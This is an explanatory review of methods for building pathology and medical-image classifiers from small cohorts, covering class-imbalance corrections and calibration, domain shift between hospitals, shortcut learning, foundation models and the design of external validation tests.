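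In the cohort of 10 cancers and 50 benign lesions, undersampling keeps each benign lesion with a probability of one in five, whatever it looks like. The number of benign lesions therefore falls to about a fifth among those with large nuclei and those with small nuclei alike. The odds of cancer rise fivefold everywhere, and dividing them by five restores the original odds. SMOTE instead adds 40 synthetic cancers in the gaps between real ones. The number of cancers may rise tenfold in the middle of the group but does not rise at all beyond the outermost cancers, so no single factor can restore the original odds.

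Liu presents this explanation as a hypothesis. The results also suggest that SMOTE had shifted the boosted trees' predicted risks only slightly, since it had barely changed their calibration. Their odds had probably not risen by the full class ratio, so dividing by that ratio made the risks too low.

One of Liu's datasets had only 34 positive cases among 2,417, and undersampling left about 50 cases for training. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the rise to the tiny training set, because a separate balanced sample of the same size gave an ECE of 0.397. But that sample had the same distorted class mix, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from that of balancing. A model that learned nothing from balanced training data would predict a risk of about 50% for everyone and have an ECE of 0.49.

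### Image networks

The best-known evidence in favour of rebalancing comes from non-medical images. In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2018), Buda, Maki and Mazurowski created imbalanced versions of three public datasets of handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet images. Oversampling gave the best AUC in almost every scenario and did not cause overfitting. AUC does not depend on the classification threshold, so the result suggests that rebalancing can help a network learn. They also recommended correcting the outputs for class frequencies when the aim is to maximise overall accuracy. Their datasets contained thousands of separate images, unlike a small pathology cohort.

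Some claims of large gains in pathology do not come from an untouched test set. Ghrabat, Ghaib and colleagues (2025), in *Effective SMOTE boost with deep learning for IDC identification in whole-slide images*, trained a network to find invasive breast cancer in small tiles from 162 slides. Of the 277,524 tiles, 28% contained cancer. They shrank each tile to 32 by 32 pixels, converted it to a list of numbers and applied SMOTE to these lists. The abstract reports a test accuracy of 98.95%.

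The paper says in one place that SMOTE was applied before the data were split, because applying it afterwards would take longer, and in another that it would be applied only to the training set. The published test results cover 5,731 tiles with cancer and 5,704 without, so the test set was balanced and probably included synthetic tiles. Its counts give an accuracy of 90%, a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94%. Even if that sensitivity and specificity are right, the positive predictive value would fall from 93% in the balanced set to 85% with the original mix of tiles.

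Classifiers that use clinical variables also need a test set that has not been resampled. In *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, the Machine Learning Consortium and OLVG Urology Consortium (2023) predicted which urology patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They report that resampling raised the AUC from 0.74 to as much as 0.93 and precision from 0.35 to as much as 0.86, but that the models overestimated risk. The gain in AUC is more than ten times Liu's, and Demircioğlu found inflation of up to 0.34 when oversampling was done before splitting the data. The result needs to be confirmed on patients left out of the resampling.

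Direct comparisons on medical images are rare. In *Deep Learning for Wound Tissue Segmentation*, Kabir, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained the same eight networks with and without standard class weights to recognise six types of tissue in photographs of wounds. They cut 147 photographs, 15 of them for testing, into tiny patches or into larger regions of similar pixels. Bone appeared in only 12 photographs and tendon in 15.

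Kabir and colleagues compared the best network with class weights to the best without, and concluded that the weights brought no significant improvement. On patches, the highest Matthews correlation was 0.66 in both groups. The weights look worse when all the networks are compared. Five of the eight scored lower with weights on patches, and the average fell from 0.47 to 0.39. On the larger regions the average hardly changed (0.32 and 0.31). The scores count common tissues more heavily, so an improvement on bone or tendon could go unnoticed, and the paper does not report the weighted networks' results for each tissue. With 15 test photographs, some of the differences between networks are also due to chance.

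Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, measured calibration in cervical cytology using 962 images, of which 612 were negative and 74 showed carcinoma. They trained three networks, drawing images from rare classes more often. In each round of cross-validation they set aside 15% of the training images, about 115, for temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by one number, T, before the softmax.

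Albzour and Lam's best single network classified 959 of the 962 images correctly. Temperature scaling reduced its expected calibration error from 0.073 to 0.004 and left accuracy unchanged. The fitted temperature was 0.25, the lowest value they allowed, so the network had been underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied. They note that this is consistent with weighted sampling, which makes all classes look equally common. They did not train a network without weighted sampling, so the cause could be something else, such as too little training. They also do not describe keeping each patient's images in one fold, so leakage may have raised the accuracy.

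Temperature scaling can't correct the shift that balanced training causes in a two-class model. It divides the log-odds by T, so a prediction of 50%, which has log-odds of zero, stays at 50% for any T. In the cohort with 10 cancers and 50 benign lesions, that prediction should become 17%. Correcting the shift requires adding a constant to the log-odds, as the odds correction and re-estimating the intercept do.

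### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Studies that favour rebalancing often report F1 or sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5, where a model trained on data with few positive cases detects few of them. Rebalancing then has a large effect, but so does lowering the threshold, and the ovarian study found similar results with either. Studies that oppose rebalancing put more weight on calibration, which rebalancing almost inevitably harms. A comparison is fair only if the uncorrected model also has a suitable threshold and both models are tested on the original mix of patients.

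Differences in AUC are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on the choice of threshold. In models trained on clinical variables, rebalancing mostly changed AUC by no more than 0.02 in either direction. Buda and colleagues found clearer gains, but their networks had to learn visual features as well as a decision rule. Rebalancing may help most in that situation, although most pathology developers now start from a frozen foundation model. With simple average pooling, the last layer is a logistic regression on the frozen features, so the ovarian study is closer to this setup than the work on ImageNet.

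The ovarian models are not a very close match, however, because they had three predictors and thousands of patients, while a last layer may be trained on 1,024 features from 60 patients. Almost all the calibration evidence comes from tables of clinical variables. None of these comparisons involved training a slide classifier on a few dozen patients with and without imbalance correction and then measuring its calibration on new patients.

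### Choosing a method for 30 to 100 patients

For a small cohort with two diagnoses, the evidence favours training on all patients without rebalancing and choosing the decision threshold on medical grounds. The equations in the previous section also predicted that, with 60 patients, a model trained without rebalancing would make the fewest errors if its threshold was moved.

A threshold chosen on medical grounds works only if the predicted probabilities are roughly right, so the team should check them on patients the model did not train on. Cross-validation allows this without setting a group aside, because it gives every patient a prediction from a model that did not train on them. If the average predicted risk differs from the observed share of cancers, the team can add one constant to all the log-odds. Re-estimating this constant on the training patients worked for van den Goorbergh and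 colleagues' regressions. But an overfitted network gives its training patients risks close to 0 or 1, so checking its probabilities on those patients would be meaningless.

A few dozen patients are enough for this one adjustment but hardly more. With 10 cancers among 60 patients, the 95% interval for the overall share of cancers runs from 9% to 28%, so even the odds for the average risk could be off by a factor of about two. Isotonic regression, which fits a whole curve, would mostly fit noise. If nearly all of the network's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a stronger L2 penalty is a better first step than recalibration.

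Class weights are a reasonable second choice, for example when a network trained in small batches never learns to recognise the rare diagnosis. They keep every patient in the training set, and in Liu's comparison they harmed calibration less than the other methods did. In a penalised logistic regression they can shift the predicted risks by nearly the full class ratio, as oversampling does, so the team should still recalibrate.

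Undersampling is the worst option because it removes patients, and the regressions in the ovarian study's simulations already failed with 50 patients and 24 predictors. SMOTE also has little to recommend it, because the odds cannot be reliably corrected afterwards.

A team with a small cohort cannot tell which method is best by trying them all on its own data. If a model has an AUC of 0.85 on 10 cancers and 50 benign lesions, the Hanley–McNeil standard error is about 0.08, more than four times the gain that Liu found with SMOTE. Comparing the methods on the same patients reduces the error somewhat, but picking the best of several scores overstates performance. It is safer to choose one method before training. A team that uses weights or resampling should also report an uncorrected model with a moved threshold, so that readers can see whether the correction did more than moving the threshold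 would.

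## Why does accuracy fall at another hospital?

A team can split its data correctly and choose a sensible threshold, and its classifier may still do worse on another hospital's patients. Part of the fall can come from leakage or tuning that raised the internal score, and part from chance, since both tests are usually small. The rest comes from domain shift, a difference in patients, slides, scanners or labels between training and use. Bayes' theorem helps to sort the causes. For any image,

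P(diagnosis | image) ∝ P(image | diagnosis) × P(diagnosis),

where the vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". A new stain or scanner changes P(image | diagnosis), because the same tumour produces a different picture. A different mix of patients changes P(diagnosis), and labelling habits change what the word "diagnosis" refers to.

### Stains, scanners and settings

Laboratories use different dyes, staining times and section thicknesses, and their scanners differ too. Suppose that a classifier's last layer adds up weighted features to give the log-odds of cancer, and that a darker stain raises feature 1 by δ₁, feature 2 by δ₂ and so on for every patient. Every patient's log-odds then change by

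w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ,

where the w values are the weights. If the sum is 2, a patient whose predicted risk should be 10% gets 45%, and one whose risk should be 30% gets 76%. The patients keep their order, so the AUC stays the same, but many more of them exceed the threshold. The breast models of Hernandez and colleagues behaved much like this at their second hospital, where the AUC barely fell but specificity dropped to almost zero. If the stain affects some tissues more than others, the order changes too and the AUC falls.

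Identical equipment does not prevent the problem. Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions*, tested networks from Sendai Open Hospital in Japan on endoscopy images from Hirosaki University Hospital. Both hospitals used the same models of endoscope and video system, but doctors had taken 21.1% of the Sendai images at high magnification, compared with 0.8% at Hirosaki. The team's software discards tiles that are too bright, too dark or blurred, and its brightness limits, which came from Sendai, removed lesions at Hirosaki that endoscopists could see clearly. Looser limits raised the number of usable lesion tiles from 39,859 to 50,064, but the features of the two hospitals' images still differed, most of all for invasive cancers.

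The Sendai networks classified 71.1% of the Hirosaki tiles correctly, with a macro-F1 of 0.397. Labelling every tile as background would have been correct for 65%. Earlier cross-validation on the Sendai images gave sensitivities of 97–100% for every class, but the folds split overlapping tiles at random, so tiles from one lesion could be in both the training and test data. Nomiya and colleagues therefore do not use those figures to calculate how much accuracy fell on the Hirosaki tiles.

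### A different mix of patients

At Sendai, 57% of the lesions were high-grade and 25% low-grade, while at Hirosaki 31% were high-grade and 64% low-grade. If an image fits both grades equally well and no other diagnosis is possible, the lesion has a 69% chance of being high-grade at Sendai and a 33% chance at Hirosaki. The Sendai networks classified 62% of Hirosaki's low-grade tiles as high-grade. Class weights should have offset some of the imbalance, so differences in lighting and magnification probably contributed too.

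Patients with the same diagnosis can also differ between hospitals. In *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022) took a network that finds breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes and tested it at Linköping University Hospital in Sweden. The network had been trained on slides from CAMELYON, a pair of public collections from five Dutch hospitals. Its AUC was 0.969 on the CAMELYON16 test slides and 0.929 on Linköping slides of sentinel nodes, the first nodes that drain a tumour.

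Lobular cancer, whose cells tend to scatter singly instead of forming clumps, accounted for about 33% of the Linköping test data and 12% of CAMELYON16. When Jarkman and colleagues left out the lobular cases, the AUC was 0.992 at Linköping and 0.976 on CAMELYON16, so the fall disappeared. With those cases included, the Linköping AUC was 0.929, with a 95% interval from 0.800 to 0.998. The test had only 51 sentinel slides, 17 of them with metastases, so chance could also explain the fall.

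The network scored much lower on nodes from a different operation. When cancer has reached the sentinel nodes, surgeons may remove as many of the other armpit nodes as they can. The score is the average share of metastases that the network found at six fixed false-alarm rates. It was 0.838 on CAMELYON16 and 0.503 on the armpit nodes. The interval for the armpit nodes was wide, from 0.201 to 0.911, because there were only 17 slides.

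The false alarms are firmer evidence because they come from more slides. On 259 slides of armpit lymph nodes without cancer, the network marked 9,088 areas as tumour, or about 35 per slide. Some of the areas it wrongly marked were dead fat or reactions to foreign material, which earlier surgery leaves behind. Sentinel nodes, which surgeons usually remove first, presumably contain less of either.

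### Artefacts and labels

Slides can also contain folds, bubbles and stray fragments of another patient's tissue. Developers often remove such areas from their training data, as the pathologists in Yoo and colleagues' study did by outlining the ducts. An ordinary classifier has no category for a stray fragment, so it assigns the fragment one of its diagnoses. European Hospital's *Lab-trained pathology AI meets real world* reports a study in which contamination greatly reduced the diagnostic accuracy of models that did well on clean samples.

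Hospitals may also label the same finding differently. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Curators labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand from the radiologists' reports. The NIH used software with hand-written rules, and for Mount Sinai the researchers trained a text classifier on 405 reports they had labelled themselves. A positive label therefore did not mean exactly the same thing in the three collections.

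In pathology, the reference diagnosis is a judgement, and pathologists at different hospitals may judge the same lesion differently. Suppose that 20 of 100 lesions are borderline and that a second hospital labels half of them differently from the first. A network that reproduced the first hospital's labels perfectly would be 90% accurate at the second. Reference labels can also be wrong. At Linköping, a network found a small metastasis on a slide that the hospital's pathologists and the study's reviewers had called negative, and a special stain confirmed it. Without the stain, the network's correct answer would have counted as an error.

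### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Training on data from several hospitals can add another problem. Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the NIH, where 1.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) on X-rays from Indiana, where 1.0% showed pneumonia.

The researchers then trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray alone. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. They also calculated that a model that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have an AUC of 0.861.

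The AUC is that high because about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia case and one X-ray without pneumonia, that are ranked correctly, with ties counting as half. Ranking by hospital alone is correct when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray is from the NIH, which is true of 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie. The total is 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86.

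A network has learned a shortcut when it uses a feature that is linked to the diagnosis only in its training data. Here the shortcut mainly inflated the internal score. Within each hospital, the pooled network did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone, with an AUC of 0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 against 0.750 at the NIH. At Indiana it did better than those two single-hospital networks, which scored 0.756 and 0.725, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the intervals overlap. Pooling the hospitals may have helped, but far less than one would expect from the pooled network's internal AUC of 0.931.

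Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each training hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well at Indiana as on the internal test. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana result was significantly lower.

Pathology slides carry signatures of the hospital that supplied them. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas. Networks could easily identify which hospital had supplied a slide, even after common colour normalisation and augmentation. Survival, mutations and tumour stage also differed between the hospitals, so a network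 could predict them partly from the signature. Howard and colleagues proposed keeping each hospital's patients in a single cross-validation fold, so that no hospital supplies both training and test slides.

Classifiers trained on rare-disease cohorts are especially at risk of learning to recognise where a case came from instead of the disease. A team may collect its patients from a referral centre and take comparison cases from its own archive, which makes the source a nearly perfect predictor of the diagnosis. Ordinary cross-validation cannot reveal that a classifier relies on the source, because the source predicts the diagnosis equally well in every fold.

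### A breast-lesion classifier at a second hospital

A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret when both cohorts are small, as in Yoo and colleagues' study. TRPV4, a channel protein, moves to the cell's outer membrane when cells crowd together in a duct, and the researchers expected a stain for it to add information to the shapes visible with H&E. Their networks sorted tissue into four classes: normal or benign; atypical hyperplasia or low-grade DCIS; high-grade DCIS; and invasive cancer. The researchers used a class-weighted loss with extra weight on invasive cancer. They also tried a class-weighted focal loss but dropped it because training was less stable.

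For each stain, the researchers trained EfficientNet-B0 and Xception networks on the Virginia cohort (69 patients) and tested them on the George Washington cohort (39 patients). The table gives patient-level scores, and the ± figures are standard deviations across the three folds.

| Stain and network | Macro-F1, Virginia | Macro-F1, George Washington | AUC, Virginia | AUC, George Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
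| H&E, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.60 ± 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.80 |
| H&E, Xception | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.89 ± 0.07 | 0.73 |
| TRPV4, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.76 ± 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.91 |
| TRPV4, Xception | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.92 |

A rough estimate of how much of the fall could be chance assumes that macro-F1 varies from sample to sample about as much as accuracy does. For H&E, the standard error is then about 0.06 for the 62 Virginia patients, 0.09 for the 31 George Washington patients with a usable slide, and 0.11 for the difference. The fall of 0.17 is about one and a half times that last figure. For TRPV4, the fall of 0.04 to 0.07 is smaller than its standard error of 0.10. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because macro-F1 is usually less stable than accuracy when some classes are small. The study therefore cannot establish that macro-F1 fell less for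 the TRPV4 networks than for the H&E networks.

The advantage of TRPV4 at George Washington itself is better supported. It was 0.24 to 0.29 in macro-F1, or two standard errors or slightly more, and it appeared with both networks, although both used the same patients.

Some of the fall may have nothing to do with the second hospital, because early stopping on the reported fold favoured the Virginia scores. But the Virginia scores come from single networks, while at George Washington the researchers averaged the outputs of three. Averaging usually helps, so the fall might have been larger with a single network.

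With H&E, EfficientNet-B0's macro-F1 fell by 0.17 but its AUC fell by only 0.04. A change in the mix of diagnoses, which differed between the hospitals, or a general shift in the model's outputs could explain this. Xception's AUC fell by 0.16, so its ranking of patients was also worse.

The results for each class come from very few patients. On H&E slides, Xception found 14% of the patients with invasive cancer, which would be one in seven, despite the extra weight on that class. With TRPV4 it found 63%, or five in eight. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that the patient-level intervals are wide, but their intervals for individual tiles are much narrower. On H&E tiles of invasive cancer, for example, EfficientNet-B0's F1 was 0.20 (interval 0.17 to 0.23). They describe resampling whole patients to calculate the tile intervals, but resampling individual tiles would give about the same width,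 so these intervals are probably too narrow.

The comparison between stains has other weaknesses. Of the 39 external patients, 31 had a usable H&E slide and 33 a usable TRPV4 slide, so the stains were not tested on exactly the same patients, which may explain some of the difference in results. The paper also describes a single automated protocol for TRPV4, with one antibody and one type of staining machine. If the TRPV4 slides varied less between the hospitals than the routine H&E slides did, the TRPV4 networks had an easier test.

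George Washington was the only external site. Both the scanner and the patients were different there, so the result cannot show which difference affected accuracy. Labelling habits probably differed little, because one team of three pathologists annotated the slides. Testing at a hospital where local pathologists labelled the slides would add that source of variation.

Most of the external patients had also appeared in an earlier study by the same group, *Cell crowding activates pro-invasive mechanotransduction pathway in high-grade DCIS via TRPV4 inhibition* (Bu, Ashby and colleagues, 2025), which reported that TRPV4 on the cell membrane is specific to high-grade DCIS in patients' tissue. The networks did not train on any George Washington images, but when the researchers chose to build a classifier on the TRPV4 stain, they already had evidence that it separated diagnoses in many of these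 patients. This is a form of data leakage through the designers' choice of stain, and it favours TRPV4 over H&E. A test at a third hospital, with patients the group had never studied, would avoid it.

### Do foundation models remove the problem?

Foundation models learn from slides from many hospitals, so their features might ignore differences between hospitals. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this with six foundation models on four datasets of skin, breast and lung cancer slides, each from two hospitals. They varied how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training slides and kept hospital and diagnosis unrelated in the test slides.

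Cramér's V measures how strongly hospital and diagnosis are linked, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. In a training set with equal numbers of cancers and benign lesions, and equal numbers from each of two hospitals, V is 0.5 when one hospital supplies 75% of the cancers and 25% of the benign lesions. At V = 1, one hospital supplies all the cancers and the other supplies all the benign lesions. A classifier that learned only to recognise the hospital would then have a balanced accuracy of 50% on the test slides.

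For most foundation models, balanced accuracy fell substantially as V rose. With attention pooling, the average over all levels of V and all four datasets was 85% for CONCH, 72% for UNI2 and 67% for KAIKO. CONCH learned from both images and text, and Carretero and colleagues suggest that this makes its features less dependent on the hospital. But the average also includes each model's accuracy when V is 0, so it doesn't measure the effect of shortcuts alone. The training sets were also small. One breast dataset had 39 lobular cancers, with at most 21 from either hospital, which makes the experiment quite similar to training on a rare disease.

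Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, using 5,036 stomach slides from five South Korean hospitals. They trained classifiers on frozen features from four hospitals to distinguish cancer from normal tissue, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. Their main model had an average AUC of 0.837, ranging from about 0.79 to 0.88 across hospitals. A much simpler method, which takes the maximum across a slide's tiles, reached 0.855 after the same adjustments, so more elaborate pooling did not make the classifiers better at new hospitals.

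The features still showed which hospital a slide came from. A classifier that compared each slide with its 15 nearest neighbours identified the right hospital for 91% of slides, whereas always guessing the largest hospital would have been right for 52%. Subtracting each hospital's average features reduced the classifier's accuracy to 71% but raised the main model's AUC by only 0.007, with an interval that included zero. Two stronger corrections reduced the hospital classifier's accuracy to below 60%, but the cancer classifiers did no better than with subtraction.

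These results are compatible with Carretero and colleagues' findings. A hospital signature in the features is harmful when the hospital also predicts the diagnosis, but in the stomach study the share of cancers was fairly similar at four of the five hospitals (29–37%) and 49% at the other. The remaining errors seem to have had a different cause. At the largest hospital, four versions of the model all misclassified the same 555 slides (21% of the total). Vanchhay and colleagues trace many of the false alarms there to normal tissue whose supporting tissue and architecture resemble those of a tumour. Correcting for the scanner would not remove such errors.

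### Correcting stains and features

Stain normalisation recolours slides to match a reference. It relies on the fact that dyes absorb light. For each colour channel,

−ln(I/I₀) = h × v_H + e × v_E,

where I is the light that passes through the tissue, I₀ the light that passes through clear glass, h and e the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin at that point, and v_H and v_E how strongly each dye absorbs that colour. Software estimates the v values for the slide, solves for h and e, and recalculates the image with the v values of the reference slide.

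Ren, Li and Chen (2026), in *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma*, point out that matching colours can overcorrect extreme stains or introduce artefacts that damage the visible structure. It also does not guarantee that a network will rely on the shape of cells. They instead built a network that separates stain-related features from structural ones and learns how much weight to give each.

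Ren and colleagues trained the network on two public collections of oral tissue, where it had AUCs of 0.980 and 0.907. On 500 images from their own hospital, the AUCs were 0.857 and 0.831. They tested only the complete method on the hospital images, so the results don't show whether the stain module reduced the fall in AUC. They also describe splitting the public collections by image, not by patient, so leakage may have raised the internal AUCs.

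Their external accuracies, 79.2% and 76.5%, were slightly below the 80% that a model would get by calling every image normal, since 400 of the 500 images were normal. In the training collections, 76% and 87% of the images showed cancer. The reported precision of 80% for the first model cannot be right for this mix of external images. Given the reported sensitivity and accuracy, precision would be about 49% for cancer, or 95% if "normal" counted as the positive class.

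Colour augmentation varies the training images so that the network learns to tolerate differences. Jarkman and colleagues trained their network on slides from five hospitals, with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, noise and blur, but it still gave 35 false alarms per slide on the armpit nodes. Augmentation covers only the differences that developers simulate, and changing colours does not add images of dead fat to the training set.

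Other methods correct the features instead of the image. ComBat, which comes from genetics, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches each feature and then reverses the change. Carretero and colleagues found that ComBat lowered average balanced accuracy in 34 of 48 combinations of dataset, foundation model and pooling method. If all the cancers come from one hospital, no calculation can separate the effects of hospital and cancer, so a correction may remove both.

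Subtracting hospital averages has a milder version of the same problem. If cancer raises a feature by d, a hospital where 49% of slides show cancer has an average 0.2d higher than one where 29% do, so subtracting the averages pushes every patient at the first hospital towards "normal". The method's main attraction is that it needs little data from a new hospital. Vanchhay and colleagues estimated the average from only ten unlabelled slides, and using more changed the results by less than 0.001.

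### Training on several hospitals

Adding hospitals to the training set gives the network examples of real differences between hospitals. Thiesen, Domanskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Histology Image Integration and Multiscale Deep Learning*, collected 867 slides of childhood sarcomas, a group of rare cancers, from three medical centres and a research network. They standardised the image resolution and stains and trained classifiers on features from foundation models. The best classifier separated rhabdomyosarcoma, the most common type, from other sarcomas with an AUC of 0.969.

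The researchers pooled slides from several centres because no single centre sees many of these tumours. But they cross-validated on the pooled slides, so the test folds contained slides from the same centres as the training folds. The AUC therefore describes performance on new patients at those centres, and it may be inflated if the centres supplied different types of tumour and the classifier learned to recognise the centre. This comparison had 681 rhabdomyosarcomas and only 66 other sarcomas, so one centre with an unusual mix could have a large effect.

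The X-ray experiments suggest that this risk can be reduced by sampling patients so that each diagnosis is equally common at every hospital. In a small cohort, that may mean discarding patients the team needs. Weighting patients keeps everyone, but it cannot help when a hospital has contributed only one diagnosis. Leaving out one hospital at a time, as Vanchhay and colleagues did, shows whether the network works without a shortcut, but does not remove the shortcut.

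### Retraining at the new hospital

A hospital can also adapt the model with slides from its own patients. Jarkman and colleagues added 118 Linköping slides to the original training data and trained the network on more of the benign areas it had misclassified as cancer. The lesion score in the table is the average share of metastases found at the six false-alarm rates.

| Measure | Original network | Retrained network |
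|---|---|---|
| AUC, sentinel nodes | 0.929 | 0.972 |
| Lesion score, sentinel nodes | 0.744 | 0.774 |
| AUC, armpit nodes | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| Lesion score, armpit nodes | 0.503 | 0.758 |
| False alarms per cancer-free armpit slide | 35 | 1.3 |

The reduction in false alarms is the clearest gain. Of the other four improvements, only the one in AUC on armpit nodes was statistically significant, and that test had seven slides with cancer. Retraining also did not solve the threshold problem. Across both kinds of node, the software still labelled 18 of 43 cancer-free test slides as having a small metastasis, a specificity of 58%.

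Nomiya and colleagues retrained at Hirosaki, starting from ImageNet weights rather than the Sendai networks. They kept each lesion's tiles in one fold and fixed the number of epochs in advance. Macro-F1 rose from 0.397 to 0.472, but the gain was uneven. The table gives the share of each tile type that the networks identified correctly.

| Tissue | Hirosaki lesions | Sendai networks | Hirosaki networks |
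|---|---|---|---|
| Background | – | 90% | 96% |
| Low-grade | 257 | 20% | 65% |
| High-grade | 126 | 68% | 42% |
| Superficially invasive | 11 | 4% | 18% |
| Deeply invasive | 8 | 30% | 16% |

The local networks were better at the most common type of lesion and worse at deeply invasive cancer, the most advanced type in the study. The local hospital had eight lesions of that type, so each network trained on about five, while Sendai had 17. A network trained locally learns the local hospital's habits instead of another's, but it may have fewer rare cases to learn from. Nomiya and colleagues did not test whether training the Sendai networks further on local lesions, or training on both hospitals' lesions, would have kept the benefit of all 25 deeply invasive cancers.

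## What makes an external test informative?

Testing at a second hospital is one of several ways to separate test patients from training patients, and each supports a different conclusion.

### Four kinds of test

| Test patients | What the score estimates | With 60 patients from one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A random part of the cohort | Performance on more patients from the same hospital and years | Possible, but cross-validation wastes fewer patients |
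| Later patients at the same hospital | Performance after time has passed | Possible if the team waits for new patients |
| Patients at another hospital | Performance of this model at that hospital | Needs a partner hospital |
| Each hospital in turn, with training on the others | How far performance varies between hospitals | Impossible |

Kleppe, Skrede and colleagues (2021), in *Designing deep learning studies in cancer diagnostics*, call the first kind internal validation, the second narrow validation and the third broad validation. They add domain validation, a test in a deliberately different setting, such as on a scanner from another manufacturer.

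A random hold-out leaves the hospital's peculiarities in both the training and test data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network for detecting hip fractures that had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures in similar patients, and to 0.52, close to guessing, when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request.

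Random splits also waste data in small cohorts. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, repeatedly drew small samples from the records of 20,207 trauma patients. They fitted a regression with 14 predictors, 10 of them noise, to 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest. With samples of 200 patients, the test AUCs varied widely and tended to be well below the AUC of 0.815 for a model trained on all the patients.

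They recommend resampling instead, preferably with the bootstrap. The team developing the model draws a random sample of its patients with replacement, retrains the model on it, and subtracts the new model's score on the original cohort from its score on the sample. The team repeats this hundreds of times and averages the differences to estimate how much overfitting raises the score. It then subtracts that average from the original model's score on its training data.

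The bootstrap suits regressions but can fail badly for a network that fits its training patients perfectly. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the patients. If the network only guesses on new patients, with an accuracy of 50%, it would score 0.63 × 100% + 0.37 × 50% = 82% on the original cohort. The estimated effect of overfitting would be 18 points, giving a "corrected" accuracy of 82% when the true accuracy is 50%. Cross-validation is safer here because it never scores a network on its own training patients. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* recommends nested cross-validation as the minimum for a single hospital with too few patients for a separate test set.

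If a team splits its cohort by date and trains on the older patients, the model may not reflect current practice. If it trains on the newer ones, the test measures performance only on past patients. Kleppe and colleagues also hold that a team should collect and process the later patients separately rather than split an existing cohort. A small team can train on all its current patients and test on those who arrive afterwards. At ten new patients a year, collecting 40 for the test would take four years.

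When a team tests a model at another hospital, it runs the model unchanged. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tests in a similar setting, which show whether a result is reproducible, from tests in a different setting, which show whether the model is transportable. If the second hospital sends its tissue to the first for staining and scanning, the model is tested on new patients but not on slides prepared in a new laboratory.

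Internal–external cross-validation, which holds out each hospital in turn, works best with many large centres. The covid-19 deterioration model used data from 74,944 patients in nine UK regions, the smallest with 3,066. Its AUC in the held-out region was always between 0.75 and 0.77, so the model transferred well within the country. With 20 patients per hospital, the standard error of an accuracy of 85% would be 8 percentage points, and chance alone could produce large differences between hospitals.

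### Conditions for a sound test

Kleppe and colleagues want external tests to work like drug trials, in which researchers fix the treatment, the patients and the main outcome before they see any results. In their ranking, a pilot is level I, a study that selects the best system is level II, and an external test is level III, or level IV if the team fixed its main analysis beforehand. A system that succeeds at level IV may go on to a randomised trial in which doctors use it.

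Fixing the main analysis in advance matters because picking the best of several models, patient groups or scores inflates external results as well as internal ones. Only 8 of the 50 external tests that Kleppe and colleagues reviewed had a main analysis fixed in advance. They recommend registering a protocol that names the main analysis and lists any secondary ones.

Their list of protocol items, PIECES, also requires the team to disclose any earlier work that could have shown how images relate to diagnoses in the external cohort. Under this rule, Yoo and colleagues would have had to mention the earlier TRPV4 study of many of the same George Washington patients.

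The team must also fix the threshold before the external test. Kleppe and colleagues warn against setting it on the external cohort, even to reach a sensitivity chosen in advance, because that hides a shift in the scores. With a new threshold, the breast models of Hernandez and colleagues would have looked much better at their second hospital. A tool that sets its threshold at each site, as MSIntuit does, can still have a fair test if the slides used to set the threshold are not in the test set. The result then describes the model together with its threshold procedure. PIECES rules out adapting a system to the external cohort during the test, so a team that subtracts a hospital's average features should first estimate those averages from slides outside the test set.

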